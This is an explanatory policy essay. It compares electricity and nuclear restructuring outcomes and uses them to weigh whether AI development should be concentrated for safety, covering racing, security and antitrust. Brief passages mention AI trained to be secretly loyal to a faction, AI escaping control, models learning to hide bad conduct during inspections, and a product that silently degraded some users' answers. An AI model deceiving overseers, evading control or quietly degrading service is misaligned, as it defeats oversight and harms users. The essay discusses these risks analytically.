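An earlier comparison of France and the United States attributed France's better nuclear performance partly to its single national monopoly and standard reactor designs, which made it easier to share lessons between sites. The United States later overtook France. Benson gives the following averages for 2009 to 2018. Availability is the share of its full output that a reactor could have supplied, and unplanned losses are output lost to problems such as equipment failures.

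| Country | Electricity industry | Availability | Unplanned losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Opened to competition early | 92.1% | 1.7% |
| United States | About half of reactors sold to independent companies | 90.8% | 1.9% |
| China | State-owned nuclear companies | 89.0% | 0.9% |
| South Korea | Subsidiary of a state-owned utility | 80.8% | 1.5% |
| France | Dominated by one former monopoly | 75.4% | 8.9% |
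| United Kingdom | Opened to competition early | 74.6% | 13.3% |

Britain ranks below China and South Korea, so competition alone does not determine reliability. Most of Britain's reactors use an unusual gas-cooled design, which makes them hard to compare with other countries' reactors.

Benson also applied the American method to 552 reactors around the world, using monthly records from 1970 to 2017. In the United States and Canada, separating privately owned reactors from the wires business raised their availability by about 6.5 to 7.5 percentage points. Elsewhere the gains were modest or absent, and results were mixed in the four European countries that restructured early. Benson called the work preliminary. An early attempt to account for why countries reformed gave smaller effects, possibly zero, but Benson did not trust the coding behind it.

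India is a different test because some of its states split up their utilities without privatising them. They moved power plants to separate generating companies that the states still owned. Benson cites a 2015 study by Malik and colleagues that found forced outages at coal plants fell by 25 percent and availability rose by 10 percent. A 25 percent fall would, for example, cut the time a plant is idle because of breakdowns from 12 percent of the year to 9 percent.

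A company that only generates power has separate accounts, so officials can see whether its plants are performing badly, and losses can't be hidden among other businesses. The Indian result matters because it concerns vertical separation, which defenders of monopoly said would harm coordination. At these plants, any such harm was smaller than the benefit of clearer responsibility.

### Did the sales make reactors less safe?

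A reactor that runs more could still be less safe if its owner puts off repairs to avoid a shutdown. Some policymakers raised this concern when the sales took place. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared sold and unsold reactors, allowing for differences in their size and technology. Hausman's summary for the London School of Economics (2014) lists four measures:

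- initiating events, meaning unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction
- fires
- escalated enforcement actions, which the regulator takes over more serious violations
- workers' exposure to radiation

All four measures of unsafe events fell after the reactors were sold, although the estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. Hausman argues that a safety problem can force a long shutdown, which costs an owner in a competitive market far more than the repair. The incentive to keep a reactor running therefore also encouraged owners to maintain it.

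Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the first measure, which they defined as emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and method, they found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant if they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only data from before 2008. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The dispute was over whether safety had improved. Neither side reported a decline, though a statistically insignificant result does not rule out a small one.

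None of the four measures captures the chance of a major accident. Researchers assume that reactors with more fires and malfunctions are also more likely to have one, but there have been too few major accidents to check. The worst accident at an American commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, happened at a plant run by a regulated utility.

Hausman also warned that the result depends on a strong regulator that can shut down unsafe plants. The law limits an owner's liability for a catastrophic accident, so profit alone gives the owner too little reason to prevent one. An owner that expects to close a reactor soon has less future profit to protect and may skip repairs. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, found that reactors with longer licence reviews later had fewer reportable safety events. This is a correlation, but it fits the view that regulation contributed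 to the safety record. The same federal regulator oversaw all the American reactors, sold and unsold, so Hausman's study compares forms of ownership under strict oversight.

### Customers' outages

Most interruptions start on local wires because of how and where those wires are built. High-voltage lines form a mesh, so if one fails, power can usually take another route. A typical local line branches out from a substation. When a tree limb breaks the line, everyone beyond the break loses power until a crew repairs it or a switch connects them to another line. There are also far more miles of local line, on shorter poles and closer to trees.

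By NERC's count, local wires account for 80 percent of interruptions, so even a large effect on the rest of the system would barely change the total. If restructuring had increased interruptions from power plants and high-voltage lines by a quarter, total interruptions would have risen by only 5 percent.

*Assessing Changes in the Reliability of the U.S. Electric Power System* (Larsen, LaCommare and colleagues, 2015) found that in years when average wind speed was 5 percent above normal, customers had 14 percent more interruptions, including those from major events. They also spent 56 percent more time without power.

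Larsen and colleagues collected up to 13 years of records from 195 utilities that sold about 70 percent of the country's electricity. After allowing for weather and differences between utilities, they found that the average time without power grew by slightly more than 1 percent a year excluding major events, and by nearly 10 percent a year including them. They expected utilities that spent more on their lines to have fewer interruptions the next year, but found no significant relationship. One possible reason is that the spending figures combined preventive work with repairs after storms.

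These figures do not show whether restructured states did worse, because Larsen and colleagues did not examine restructuring as a factor. The comparison would also have been difficult with their data, which covered only 18 percent of electricity sales across Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, all of which kept their integrated utilities.

Restructuring could still have affected local wires indirectly, through the frozen or capped rates that often came with it. In a 2010 study of 78 large American utilities from 1993 to 1999, Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka found that outages lasted longer under price caps and similar rules but were not significantly more frequent. One would expect this if companies employed fewer repair crews, since each repair would take longer but branches would fall as often as before. The effect disappeared where regulators also set standards for service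 quality.

Evidence from other countries also suggests that quality rules work. *Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services* (Weiss, Ravillard and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 distribution companies in Latin America and the Caribbean from 2003 to 2019. After regulators introduced financial incentives for quality, SAIDI fell by an average of 40 percent and SAIFI by 45 percent. Regulators may have acted because service was already bad, in which case it may have been likely to improve anyway. The study uses a statistical method designed to correct for this, but the correction depends on the method's assumptions. In Italy, rewards and penalties tied to outages affected how much distributors invested between 2004 and 2009, which suggests that such rules can work by changing investment.

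Studies of European networks disagree about whether separating them from power plants made them less reliable. An analysis of 14 countries from 2001 to 2010 concluded that it did. A later analysis of 15 developed countries found no significant effect on how long network disturbances lasted. But it had network data for only eight European countries at first and 11 later, so one bad year in one country could change the result.

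### Did restructuring reduce spare capacity?

The 15-country analysis found clearer effects on generating capacity. It used data from 1987 to 2013 and scored each country on three reforms: letting new companies enter the market, privatising state-owned companies, and separating generation from the networks. It measured spare capacity as available capacity divided by peak demand, a ratio that averaged 1.19. The table gives the estimated effect of moving from no reform to the highest level of reform in the data.

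| Reform | Capacity relative to peak demand | Share of electricity imported |
|---|---|---|
| Entry by new companies | −0.17 | +7 percentage points |
| Privatisation | +0.15 | No significant effect |
| Vertical separation | −0.22 | −5 percentage points |

Entry and separation reduced spare capacity, while weaker evidence suggests that privatisation increased it. New companies can enter a market by importing power instead of building plants, which may explain why entry increased imports. Separation may reduce investment because a generator that does not control the lines cannot be sure a new line will be ready when its plant is.

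The analysis exaggerates the danger by describing full market entry as cutting the average ratio from 1.19 to 1.02, which would leave almost no margin for breakdowns. The average country had already opened its market to some extent, so the remaining drop would be smaller. Some of the decline may also have been the saving that reformers wanted, because a regulated utility earns a return on the plants it builds and so has a reason to build too many. The analysis did not test whether lower margins led to more blackouts.

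There is still good reason to expect too little investment in power plants in competitive markets. Wholesale price caps are usually below the cost of a blackout, as the Texas cap was in 2021. Plants are also large, expensive and slow to build, and future prices are uncertain. Investors who wait for shortages before building will be years too late to prevent them.

### Who must make sure there are enough plants?

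Before restructuring, the local utility had to meet its customers' demand. It forecast that demand, asked state regulators to approve new plants, and charged customers for the ones they approved. Restructuring removed the duty to meet demand from many utilities, and the companies that bought their plants did not take it on.

Regions replaced the duty in different ways. Texas relies mainly on high prices during shortages. California regulators require electricity retailers to sign contracts for enough capacity to serve their customers. PJM, New England and New York hold capacity auctions. PJM's auction works as follows:

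1. PJM forecasts peak demand for a future year and adds a reserve.
2. It reduces each plant's capacity to reflect how much it is likely to produce when supply is tight. A 500-megawatt plant might count as 400 megawatts.
3. Owners offer their capacity at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. The last accepted offer generally sets the price for everyone.
4. Electricity suppliers pay the cost according to their customers' demand at peak times.
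5. Owners must offer their power during the year and pay penalties if their plants fail in an emergency.

At a price of $300 per megawatt-day, a plant that counts as 400 megawatts would receive $43.8 million a year on top of what it earned from selling electricity. In theory, a shortage raises the price, which attracts new plants. But the auction sets the price for only one year, while a gas plant's investors may need decades to recover their money.

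### Data centres and the return of utility ownership

Demand from data centres has put this system under strain. PJM's main capacity price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $270 for the next year. The next two auctions reached a price cap, at about $329 and $333. The second, in December 2025, still left PJM about 6,600 megawatts short of its target. PJM's independent market monitor attributed nearly half of the roughly $47 billion cost of these three auctions to existing and expected data centres. Retiring plants and stricter rules for counting capacity, which PJM adopted after Winter Storm Elliott, also raised prices.

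Customers were therefore paying much more with no assurance that new plants would be built. In 2025 Pennsylvania legislators introduced bills to let local wires companies own power plants again, and PPL, one of the state's largest utilities, backed the idea. Exelon, which had separated its power plants from its utilities in 2022, also said it was willing to build new plants. In January 2026 the White House and several governors urged PJM to hold a special auction offering 15-year contracts for new plants, paid for by the companies that own data centres.

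All the companies in this dispute have money at stake. Regulated utilities would profit from a right to build more. Independent generators oppose the change, and a shortage raises the price they receive for their existing plants.

### The case for integration and the case for markets

Peter Van Doren and Jerry Taylor argued against restructuring in *Rethinking Electricity Restructuring* (2004), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually favours competition. They preferred much more thorough deregulation than the states had carried out. If that was politically impossible, they wanted restructured states to return to an updated form of regulated, integrated utilities. They thought companies in a truly free market would probably have integrated anyway.

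Their argument has a sound basis in how grids work. A new plant near a city can substitute for a new line from a distant plant. A company that owns both plants and lines can choose the cheaper option and build everything on one schedule, while separate owners have to negotiate or wait for a regulator to decide. Current advocates add that regulated utilities can borrow more cheaply, because investors expect customers' rates to cover the cost. They also argue that a utility can start building without waiting for high prices.

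An integrated utility may avoid building lines that would let rivals sell cheaper power in its territory. When it makes a bad investment, its customers usually pay for much of it. Georgia Power and its partners finished two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original $14 billion estimate. In South Carolina, two utilities abandoned a pair of reactors in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, and customers are still paying for them. Investors in a competitive market bear more of such losses, so they are more careful but slower to build.

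Utility ownership would not remove the other obstacles to new supply, such as the shortage of gas turbines and grid connections that can take years. NERC warns of future shortages in PJM and Texas, but also in areas where regulated utilities own most of the plants, such as MISO. Returning to utility ownership would probably make it more certain that new plants get built, but the studies of power plants give no reason to expect plants to run better.

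The choice also depends on how much of the forecast demand is real. Developers often ask several utilities for power before deciding where to build, so the same data centre can appear in more than one forecast. In July 2025 Ohio regulators required new large data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they request for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests then fell from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000. Plants built to meet the original requests would have had more than twice the capacity that developers were prepared to pay for, and the utility's other customers might have had to pay for the rest.

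## Why do some people say AI must be concentrated to be safe?

Some people make a similar argument about advanced AI, which they think will be safer if only one or very few organisations develop it. They fear that rivals will cut corners, and that each extra developer is another place where an accident or theft could happen. Their opponents fear the power that so few developers would hold, and doubt that those developers would catch their own mistakes. The worry about rivals cutting corners is sound, but it supports enforceable safety rules as much as it supports having fewer developers.

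### What "concentration" can mean

People use the word for four different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who builds the leading systems | What makes it different |
|---|---|---|
| One state-backed project | One organisation | The government merges existing projects or closes all but the leader |
| A few private companies | A few rivals | High costs or strict rules keep newcomers out |
| Restricted access | Any number of developers | Developers decide who may use or study their best models |
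| Permission to cooperate | Any number of developers | Rivals may agree on safety rules or a slower pace |

A good argument for one of these may not support another. Rivals that agree to slow down are still separate companies, with separate staff who might notice trouble. The number of developers also doesn't determine who can use the models, since a single project could sell access to everyone and competing companies could keep their best models to themselves.

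Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares having one Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) with having several. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Hadshar and Davidson found it very unclear whether one project would be better, but their best guess was that it would probably be worse, mainly because it would concentrate power.

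### Racing and cutting corners

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Many people in the industry share the worry. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework for slowing development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

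An invented example shows why a company might hurry even though it knows the danger. Two companies are competing to build a system worth $100 billion to whichever finishes first. Each can take time for safety work or skip it. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to win, but if only one skips the work, it wins four times in five. The winner's system has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster if the company did the safety work and a 10 percent chance if it didn't. A disaster costs each company $100 billion, whoever caused it, and costs everyone else far more.

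| | Chance of disaster | Company A's expected gain | Company B's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 2% | $48 billion | $48 billion |
| A hurries, B is careful | 8.4% | $71.6 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Both hurry | 10% | $40 billion | $40 billion |

A gains more by hurrying whether or not B hurries. If B hurries and A doesn't, A will probably lose. B reasons the same way, so both hurry. Each then expects to gain $8 billion less than if both had been careful, and the world faces five times the risk.

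A company with no rival would expect $98 billion if it was careful and $90 billion if it hurried, so it would be careful. But if four companies competed, and hurrying gave each the same advantage over a careful rival as it does when there are two, all four would hurry, just as the two do. Merging the four into two would therefore leave the risk at 10 percent.

A $30 billion fine for skipping the safety work would also make each company better off being careful, whatever the other did. But the regulator imposing it would have to tell careful work from hurried work, which is hard with a new technology. A monopoly would skip the safety work too if finishing early earned it more than an extra $8 billion.

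One Western project would still have foreign competitors. Hadshar and Davidson expected China to respond by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal American technology. Pooling the West's computing power might give the United States a longer lead, and so time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But bureaucracy could use up that lead, and politicians who had created the project to beat China might refuse to pause it.

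Some of their critics thought a slower pace would be the main benefit of a single project. One pointed to nuclear fusion, where progress stalled after one approach won most of the funding. Others replied that fusion had stalled for lack of better magnets and materials. The Manhattan Project can't show whether a single project slows progress, because hardly anyone in the West was building an atomic bomb before it started.

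Competition can also make companies more careful. Hadshar and Davidson note that rivals have reasons to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They may also build safer products, if customers want them and can tell the difference. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a race to the top. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take much more interest in the practice.

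This account comes from Amodei, who heads the company it flatters. He also conceded that the race to the top works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. By September 2026 he no longer thought competition on safety was enough, and was asking for a coordinated slowdown.

### More projects, more chances of disaster

Another argument is that each additional project is another chance to build a dangerous system. If each has an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, five projects together have a 9.6 percent chance of causing at least one. A critic of Hadshar and Davidson thought they had missed this argument. The argument assumes that one bad system could do irreparable harm before well-behaved systems or their owners could stop it.

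In his November essay, Amodei rejected the idea of AI as "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He was discussing whether to build AI at all, but the objection applies here too. The risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, so a single project with a 10 percent risk would be more dangerous than the five careful ones together. Amodei added that well-built AI could help defend against badly built AI.

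His reply weakens the arithmetic but does not remove the problem. With many developers, the total risk depends heavily on the least careful one, and Anthropic's precautions cannot make a rival careful. But developers that use similar methods may make the same mistakes, so five projects may carry fewer than five independent chances of failure.

### One target or several

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computers can run the model without the safeguards its developer put around it. Each company that holds a dangerous model is another place a spy or criminal could steal it from.

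A single project could have the government's best security and more money to spend on protection. Critics of Hadshar and Davidson added that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one. More projects also mean more people who could leak what they know.

But one very capable system would be a more valuable target. Hadshar and Davidson expected it to attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. A large enough project could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller ones combined. The government could instead provide strong security for several companies or require them to pay for it.

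They concluded that a single project would be harder to steal from but that thieves would try harder. A single project might therefore keep model weights from criminals and small states but not from China, which has the most resources and the strongest motive. The weakest-link argument is strongest when the companies' models are about equally capable. If one company is far ahead, a thief who steals from another gets an inferior model.

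### Inspection, money and agreement

A regulator with few experts can watch three companies more closely than thirty. Amodei proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. But the United States has thousands of banks, and regulators post resident staff only at the largest. AI regulators could do the same, because small developers without the most capable systems need less supervision.

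Safety research may also need large budgets. Training a new leading model costs billions of dollars, and Amodei described current models as "an almost endless gold mine" for studying how to build AI well. Researchers who cannot examine those models may be studying problems that no longer matter. This favours large companies, but not a monopoly. Hadshar and Davidson pointed out that high costs leave room for two developers if total revenue is more than twice the cost of building one model. If a model costs $10 billion to build and the market is worth $25 billion, two companies can split the market and both make a profit.

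A few companies can also agree on a slowdown more easily than many can. Four companies have six pairs of rivals that must trust each other, and twenty have 190. On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei published his first essay, the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind all responded favourably in public. Such a quick response would be hard to imagine in an industry with fifty leading companies.

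### The case against concentration

Hadshar and Davidson argued that a single project, with no competitor that had similar technology, would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public, so everyone else would have less access to them. They also argued that it would work closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. If someone trained its AI to be secretly loyal to one person or faction, few outsiders would have the skill to notice, and that loyalty could help a small group to seize power.

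Rules could limit the project's power, for instance by requiring it to let other companies adapt and sell its models or by barring it from political lobbying. Hadshar and Davidson doubted that such limits would last. Competition can restrain a company because mistreated customers may leave for a rival, but a government can repeal a rule, and the project might grow powerful enough to ignore one.

Others object even to a well-run project. People with great power no longer need the approval or cooperation of others, which can change how they behave. A project that could dominate the world would also attract people who want to dominate it. Even if its leaders were kind, everyone else would depend on their goodwill.

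Amodei has acknowledged a version of this problem. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, noting that they control large data centres and have the most expertise in using their models, and that some could influence hundreds of millions of users.

Concentration also spreads mistakes. If most hospitals, banks and government offices used the same model, a flaw in it would affect all of them, just as one software fault affected AT&T's long-distance switches across the country in 1990. Using several models would give some protection, unless their developers had all made the same error.

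In July 2026, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argued in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that "Safety is error correction". He wrote that medicine, aviation and engineering became safer because capable people could openly challenge accepted ideas. In AI, he saw a "permissioned frontier", where a few private companies decide who may work with the best systems.

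Konwinski's main example of restricted access was an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen its product's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Researchers protested, and the company reversed the policy. Konwinski objected that Anthropic had assumed the decision was its to make. But outside criticism also worked in this case, because people who used the product could object to the policy. A regulator that depended on one developer for its facts would be less likely to catch such a problem. The Defense Department had a similar difficulty when it studied the Bell System with AT&T's help.

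Konwinski proposed a "research commons", in which universities, companies and government would give independent scientists enough computing power to work on advanced AI. He admitted that it would not match the largest companies' budgets. Open research also carries a risk, because knowledge that helps a scientist find a dangerous flaw may help an attacker exploit it. Konwinski took this risk seriously but did not weigh it against the benefits of open research.

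Critics of Hadshar and Davidson raised a stronger objection, that the danger of a powerful few matters only if people remain in control of AI. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes control below 10 percent, and said that a much higher estimate could change their conclusion. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe is likely may reasonably accept concentrated human power to prevent it. One critic said that nobody wants many independent owners of other weapons of mass destruction.

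That trade is worthwhile only if the single project is careful. Some people who favoured central control in principle opposed a government project because they expected the government to appoint someone who did not understand the danger. Hadshar and Davidson thought that getting a good version of either arrangement mattered more than which arrangement was chosen. One compromise is for a central project to train and test the most powerful models, and for several companies to adapt them and sell access.

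### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

Companies could slow down together without merging, but American law restricts agreements between competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, without considering their benefits. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing whether an agreement harms competition more than it helps.

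*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reported that AI companies feared antitrust trouble if they worked together on safety, and that Anthropic had asked regulators to say what was allowed. In March 2026 an article on Lawfare, a legal website, suggested that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. That June, after Anthropic had raised the possibility of a verified pause, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that the law might prevent one. Senators also tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

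Amodei's September essay made the issue urgent. He wrote that the government need not take part in talks between companies, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would not wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

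On 18 September four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly. They want an injunction and triple damages on behalf of paying subscribers nationwide. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes their argument that consumers are harmed when products improve more slowly than they would under competition.

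The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports. It treats Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the risk, and OpenAI's refusal to wait as a sign that they went ahead anyway.

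The plaintiffs can easily establish the facts from the public record, but they still have to show an agreement. Executives who praise the same essay may only share the view that a slowdown would be wise. The weeks of joint work are stronger evidence of an agreement, though companies can work together on safety without agreeing how fast to develop their products.

Profit is a poor test of whether such an agreement is honest. In the invented race, a pact to be careful would raise each company's expected gain from $40 billion to $48 billion and cut the risk of disaster from 10 percent to 2 percent, but customers would wait longer. A court would have to decide whether safety can count in the pact's favour. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's defence that its ban on competitive bidding was needed because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

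In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which antitrust experts answered a question about such agreements. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One recommended that companies ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which tells them whether the department would challenge a particular plan. Another warned that industries had often used safety to justify standards that harmed competition, as the makers of steel conduit did when they packed a vote on plastic tubing. One opposed an exemption, arguing that AI companies needed regulation before they released their systems.

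Guidance would probably be enough to protect the sharing of test results and safety methods. It is less likely to protect an agreement on how fast each company may improve its products, because such an agreement limits competition directly. In his November essay, Amodei asked for legislation instead, including limits on how fast AI may improve itself. A company that obeyed such a law would not need an agreement with its rivals.

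### Who would gain

Most people who take a side have something to gain from it.

| Argument | Who would gain if it prevailed |
|---|---|
| Fewer developers race less | Companies already in the lead |
| One project is easier to protect | Security agencies and the chosen developer |
| Few companies are easier to inspect | Regulators, and companies that can afford inspection |
| Safety work needs large budgets | The richest companies |
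| Few companies can agree to slow down | The leaders, whose rivals could not easily overtake them |
| Concentrated power is dangerous | Smaller developers and researchers outside the leading companies |
| Joint slowdowns harm consumers | Subscribers, and lawyers who would share any damages |

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that in his personal opinion, companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that companies had sought a broad exemption, although Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and proposed a different structure for safety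 talks.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he did not want the industry to police itself. Amodei had presented a coordinated slowdown as a way to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

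These interests are good reasons to ask for evidence and outside enforcement, but they do not make the arguments wrong. A company that leads a race may want it to slow down for its own benefit and still be right that the race is dangerous.

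## Does the record of telephones and electricity support that claim?

The record mostly does not support the claim. Neither network became generally less reliable after its monopoly ended, and the largest telephone failure of 1990 and 1991 almost certainly began inside a single company that ran the same software everywhere. But both industries had trouble when nobody was clearly responsible for the whole network, and governments had to rebuild some of the coordination that the monopolies had provided. The record therefore supports having a strong coordinator more than having a single developer. That lesson applies only partly to AI, because the harms people fear from AI are unlike power cuts.

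### The arguments one by one

| Argument for concentrating AI | Closest evidence | Does the record support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals cut corners | A supplier skipped software tests in 1991, and outages lasted longer under price caps, but sold reactors showed no measured loss of safety | Only where rules were weak |
| Each extra developer adds a chance of disaster | AT&T's crash in 1990 and FirstEnergy's failure in 2003 | It points both ways |
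| One project is easier to protect from theft | None | No evidence |
| A few companies are easier to inspect | Defense officials could not check AT&T's facts, while winter rules now cover 1,314 owners of power plants | No |
| Safety work needs large budgets | AT&T reinforced key buildings and recovered the cost through regulated rates | Partly |
| Fewer companies coordinate more easily | Delays in military orders after 1984, and confusion in Ohio in 2003 | Yes |

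Most of the serious damage that the monopolies' defenders predicted did not happen. Badly made equipment could harm the telephone network, as AT&T said, but AT&T did not have to own the equipment to prevent that harm. An AI company could make the same mistake by describing a danger correctly and then recommending a remedy that serves its own interests.

Competition led companies to cut corners mainly where no rule stopped them. Price caps lengthened power cuts, but not in states that also set standards for service quality. The new owners of nuclear reactors ran them harder without a measured decline in safety, but a federal regulator had the power to shut the reactors down. The reactor studies counted fires and malfunctions, not meltdowns, so they don't rule out a higher risk of a rare catastrophe.

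Having several telephone companies limited the damage from some failures but not others. When AT&T's switches failed together in 1990, customers could still call through Sprint or MCI. Separate ownership gave no such protection in 1991, because two regional companies had installed the same faulty software.

A rival that keeps working helps when the harm is a lost service, but it helps much less when one company can hurt everybody. The closest example is the 2003 blackout, when FirstEnergy's mistakes cut off power to people in New York and Ontario who weren't its customers, and careful utilities elsewhere could not protect them. If a careless AI developer could cause harm that widely, each new developer would add risk. Congress faced this problem with the many companies that own and run the grid, and it required them all to meet the same standards instead of merging them.

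The best evidence in favour of monopoly comes from the years of transition. Military orders for long-distance circuits took several times as long after the Bell System split, and in 2003 two power system operators had to telephone each other to learn which lines were working. Competition also gave power companies reasons to hide breakdowns and skimp on work that mainly protected their neighbours, which made voluntary rules less dependable. The claim about voluntary rules rests mainly on the companies' incentives, because nobody measured compliance before and after the markets opened.

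### Both break-ups kept a coordinator

Both reforms divided ownership but kept somebody responsible for the whole network, or soon put somebody in place. The telephone industry had the decree's rules on connections, a shared research company called Bellcore and a national centre for emergency repairs. In electricity, system operators supervised by FERC balanced the grid in many of the restructured states.

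The good results after the break-ups occurred under competition with a coordinator, so they provide almost no evidence about competition without one. Optimists who cite the telephone network to show that AI companies need no common rules overlook the common rules that network had.

Some of the worst results came where the coordinator was weak or worked under bad rules. California had a system operator, but the state's market rules required utilities to buy power at prices a few sellers could push up. In Ohio, FirstEnergy had not given MISO full authority over its system. Texas had a skilled operator that saved the grid with minutes to spare in 2021, but no federal standard required plant owners to protect their equipment against cold.

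The years from the opening of the electricity markets until June 2007 come closest to a test of competition under voluntary rules. Large blackouts were about as frequent as before, although they included the enormous one of 2003. The test is imperfect because system operators and FERC were active throughout. In an older example, from the telephone industry, rival companies often refused to connect their networks after Bell's patents expired in the 1890s, and some businesses had to rent two telephones to reach all their customers.

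AI companies coordinate less than power companies did in 2003. Their main joint body is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on managing risk. When Mark Thomas, who studies AI governance, wrote about it for Lawfare, every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it. Membership was voluntary, and the group had no legal authority or government supervision.

An AI coordinator's job would also be closer to NERC's, which is to write standards, check that companies follow them and find out why something failed. It would not have to balance AI models against one another second by second, as a system operator balances power plants.

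### Where the analogy fails

Outages are frequent, and companies can count them. GAO found 1,006 large telephone outages in two years, enough to sort by cause and compare. A catastrophe caused by AI might happen once or never. Suppose the yearly chance is 2 percent under one arrangement and 4 percent under another. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe would be 82 percent under the first and 66 percent under the second, so ten years without one would do little to show which arrangement is safer.

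Regulators of other rare disasters study smaller warnings. Nuclear inspectors track unplanned changes in a reactor's power, and NERC tracks relays that act when they should not. AI developers could likewise report stolen model weights or models that evade their controls. This is a good reply, but it assumes the warnings stay visible. Training that punishes bad conduct may teach a model to hide it during inspections, which a relay cannot learn to do.

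Crews can also repair a network. AT&T's engineers restored service nine hours after the crash of 1990, and the industry learned from it. Some of the AI harms people fear would leave nobody able to learn from them, or would spread irreversibly once somebody had copied a model. Developers can still withdraw a model that runs only on their own computers. The FCC's registration programme for telephones shows that a regulator can check for danger in advance. Rules that apply before release suit AI better than fines after an accident.

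Telephone companies and utilities also had to connect with one another, which gave them a shared interest in common standards. A telephone carrier had little to sell if its customers could not call its rival's customers. AI companies can operate without connecting to one another. Connection also made the standards enforceable, because network operators could refuse to connect equipment that broke the rules.

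Damage can still pass between AI companies. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, reports that the public learned that month of an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, first from Hugging Face and five days later from the attacker's side. A serious accident at one developer could also bring strict regulation on all of them, so they share an interest in preventing it.

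Something like disconnection is also possible here, since every leading AI developer needs scarce chips and large data centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that governments might stop a company that breaks safety rules from accumulating the most advanced chips. It also proposes holding the largest training runs at a few highly secure sites under an American-led partnership. The paper evidently treats regulation and concentration as compatible.

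A power company that fell behind one year could recover the next, so losing a little time to maintenance cost it only a little money. An AI company has a far stronger reason to hurry if it expects the first developer of a much more powerful system to win everything, and the electricity record doesn't show how companies behave under that pressure. The skipped tests of 1991 show only that a supplier may drop a safeguard when much less is at stake.

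This reply depends on whether competition in AI will end with a decisive winner. If companies go on competing for customers for decades, each has a reputation and future profits to protect, like a reactor owner who makes repairs because a long shutdown would cost more. Someone who expects a winner within a few years should give the record of telephones and electricity much less weight.

Finally, AI has never been a regulated monopoly. The Bell System and the old utilities had captive customers, and regulators let them recover the cost of spare lines and solid buildings. Much of the reliability that people credit to monopoly came from that arrangement. An AI monopoly would not automatically have a regulator, a duty to serve the public or a reason to spend more than it had to.

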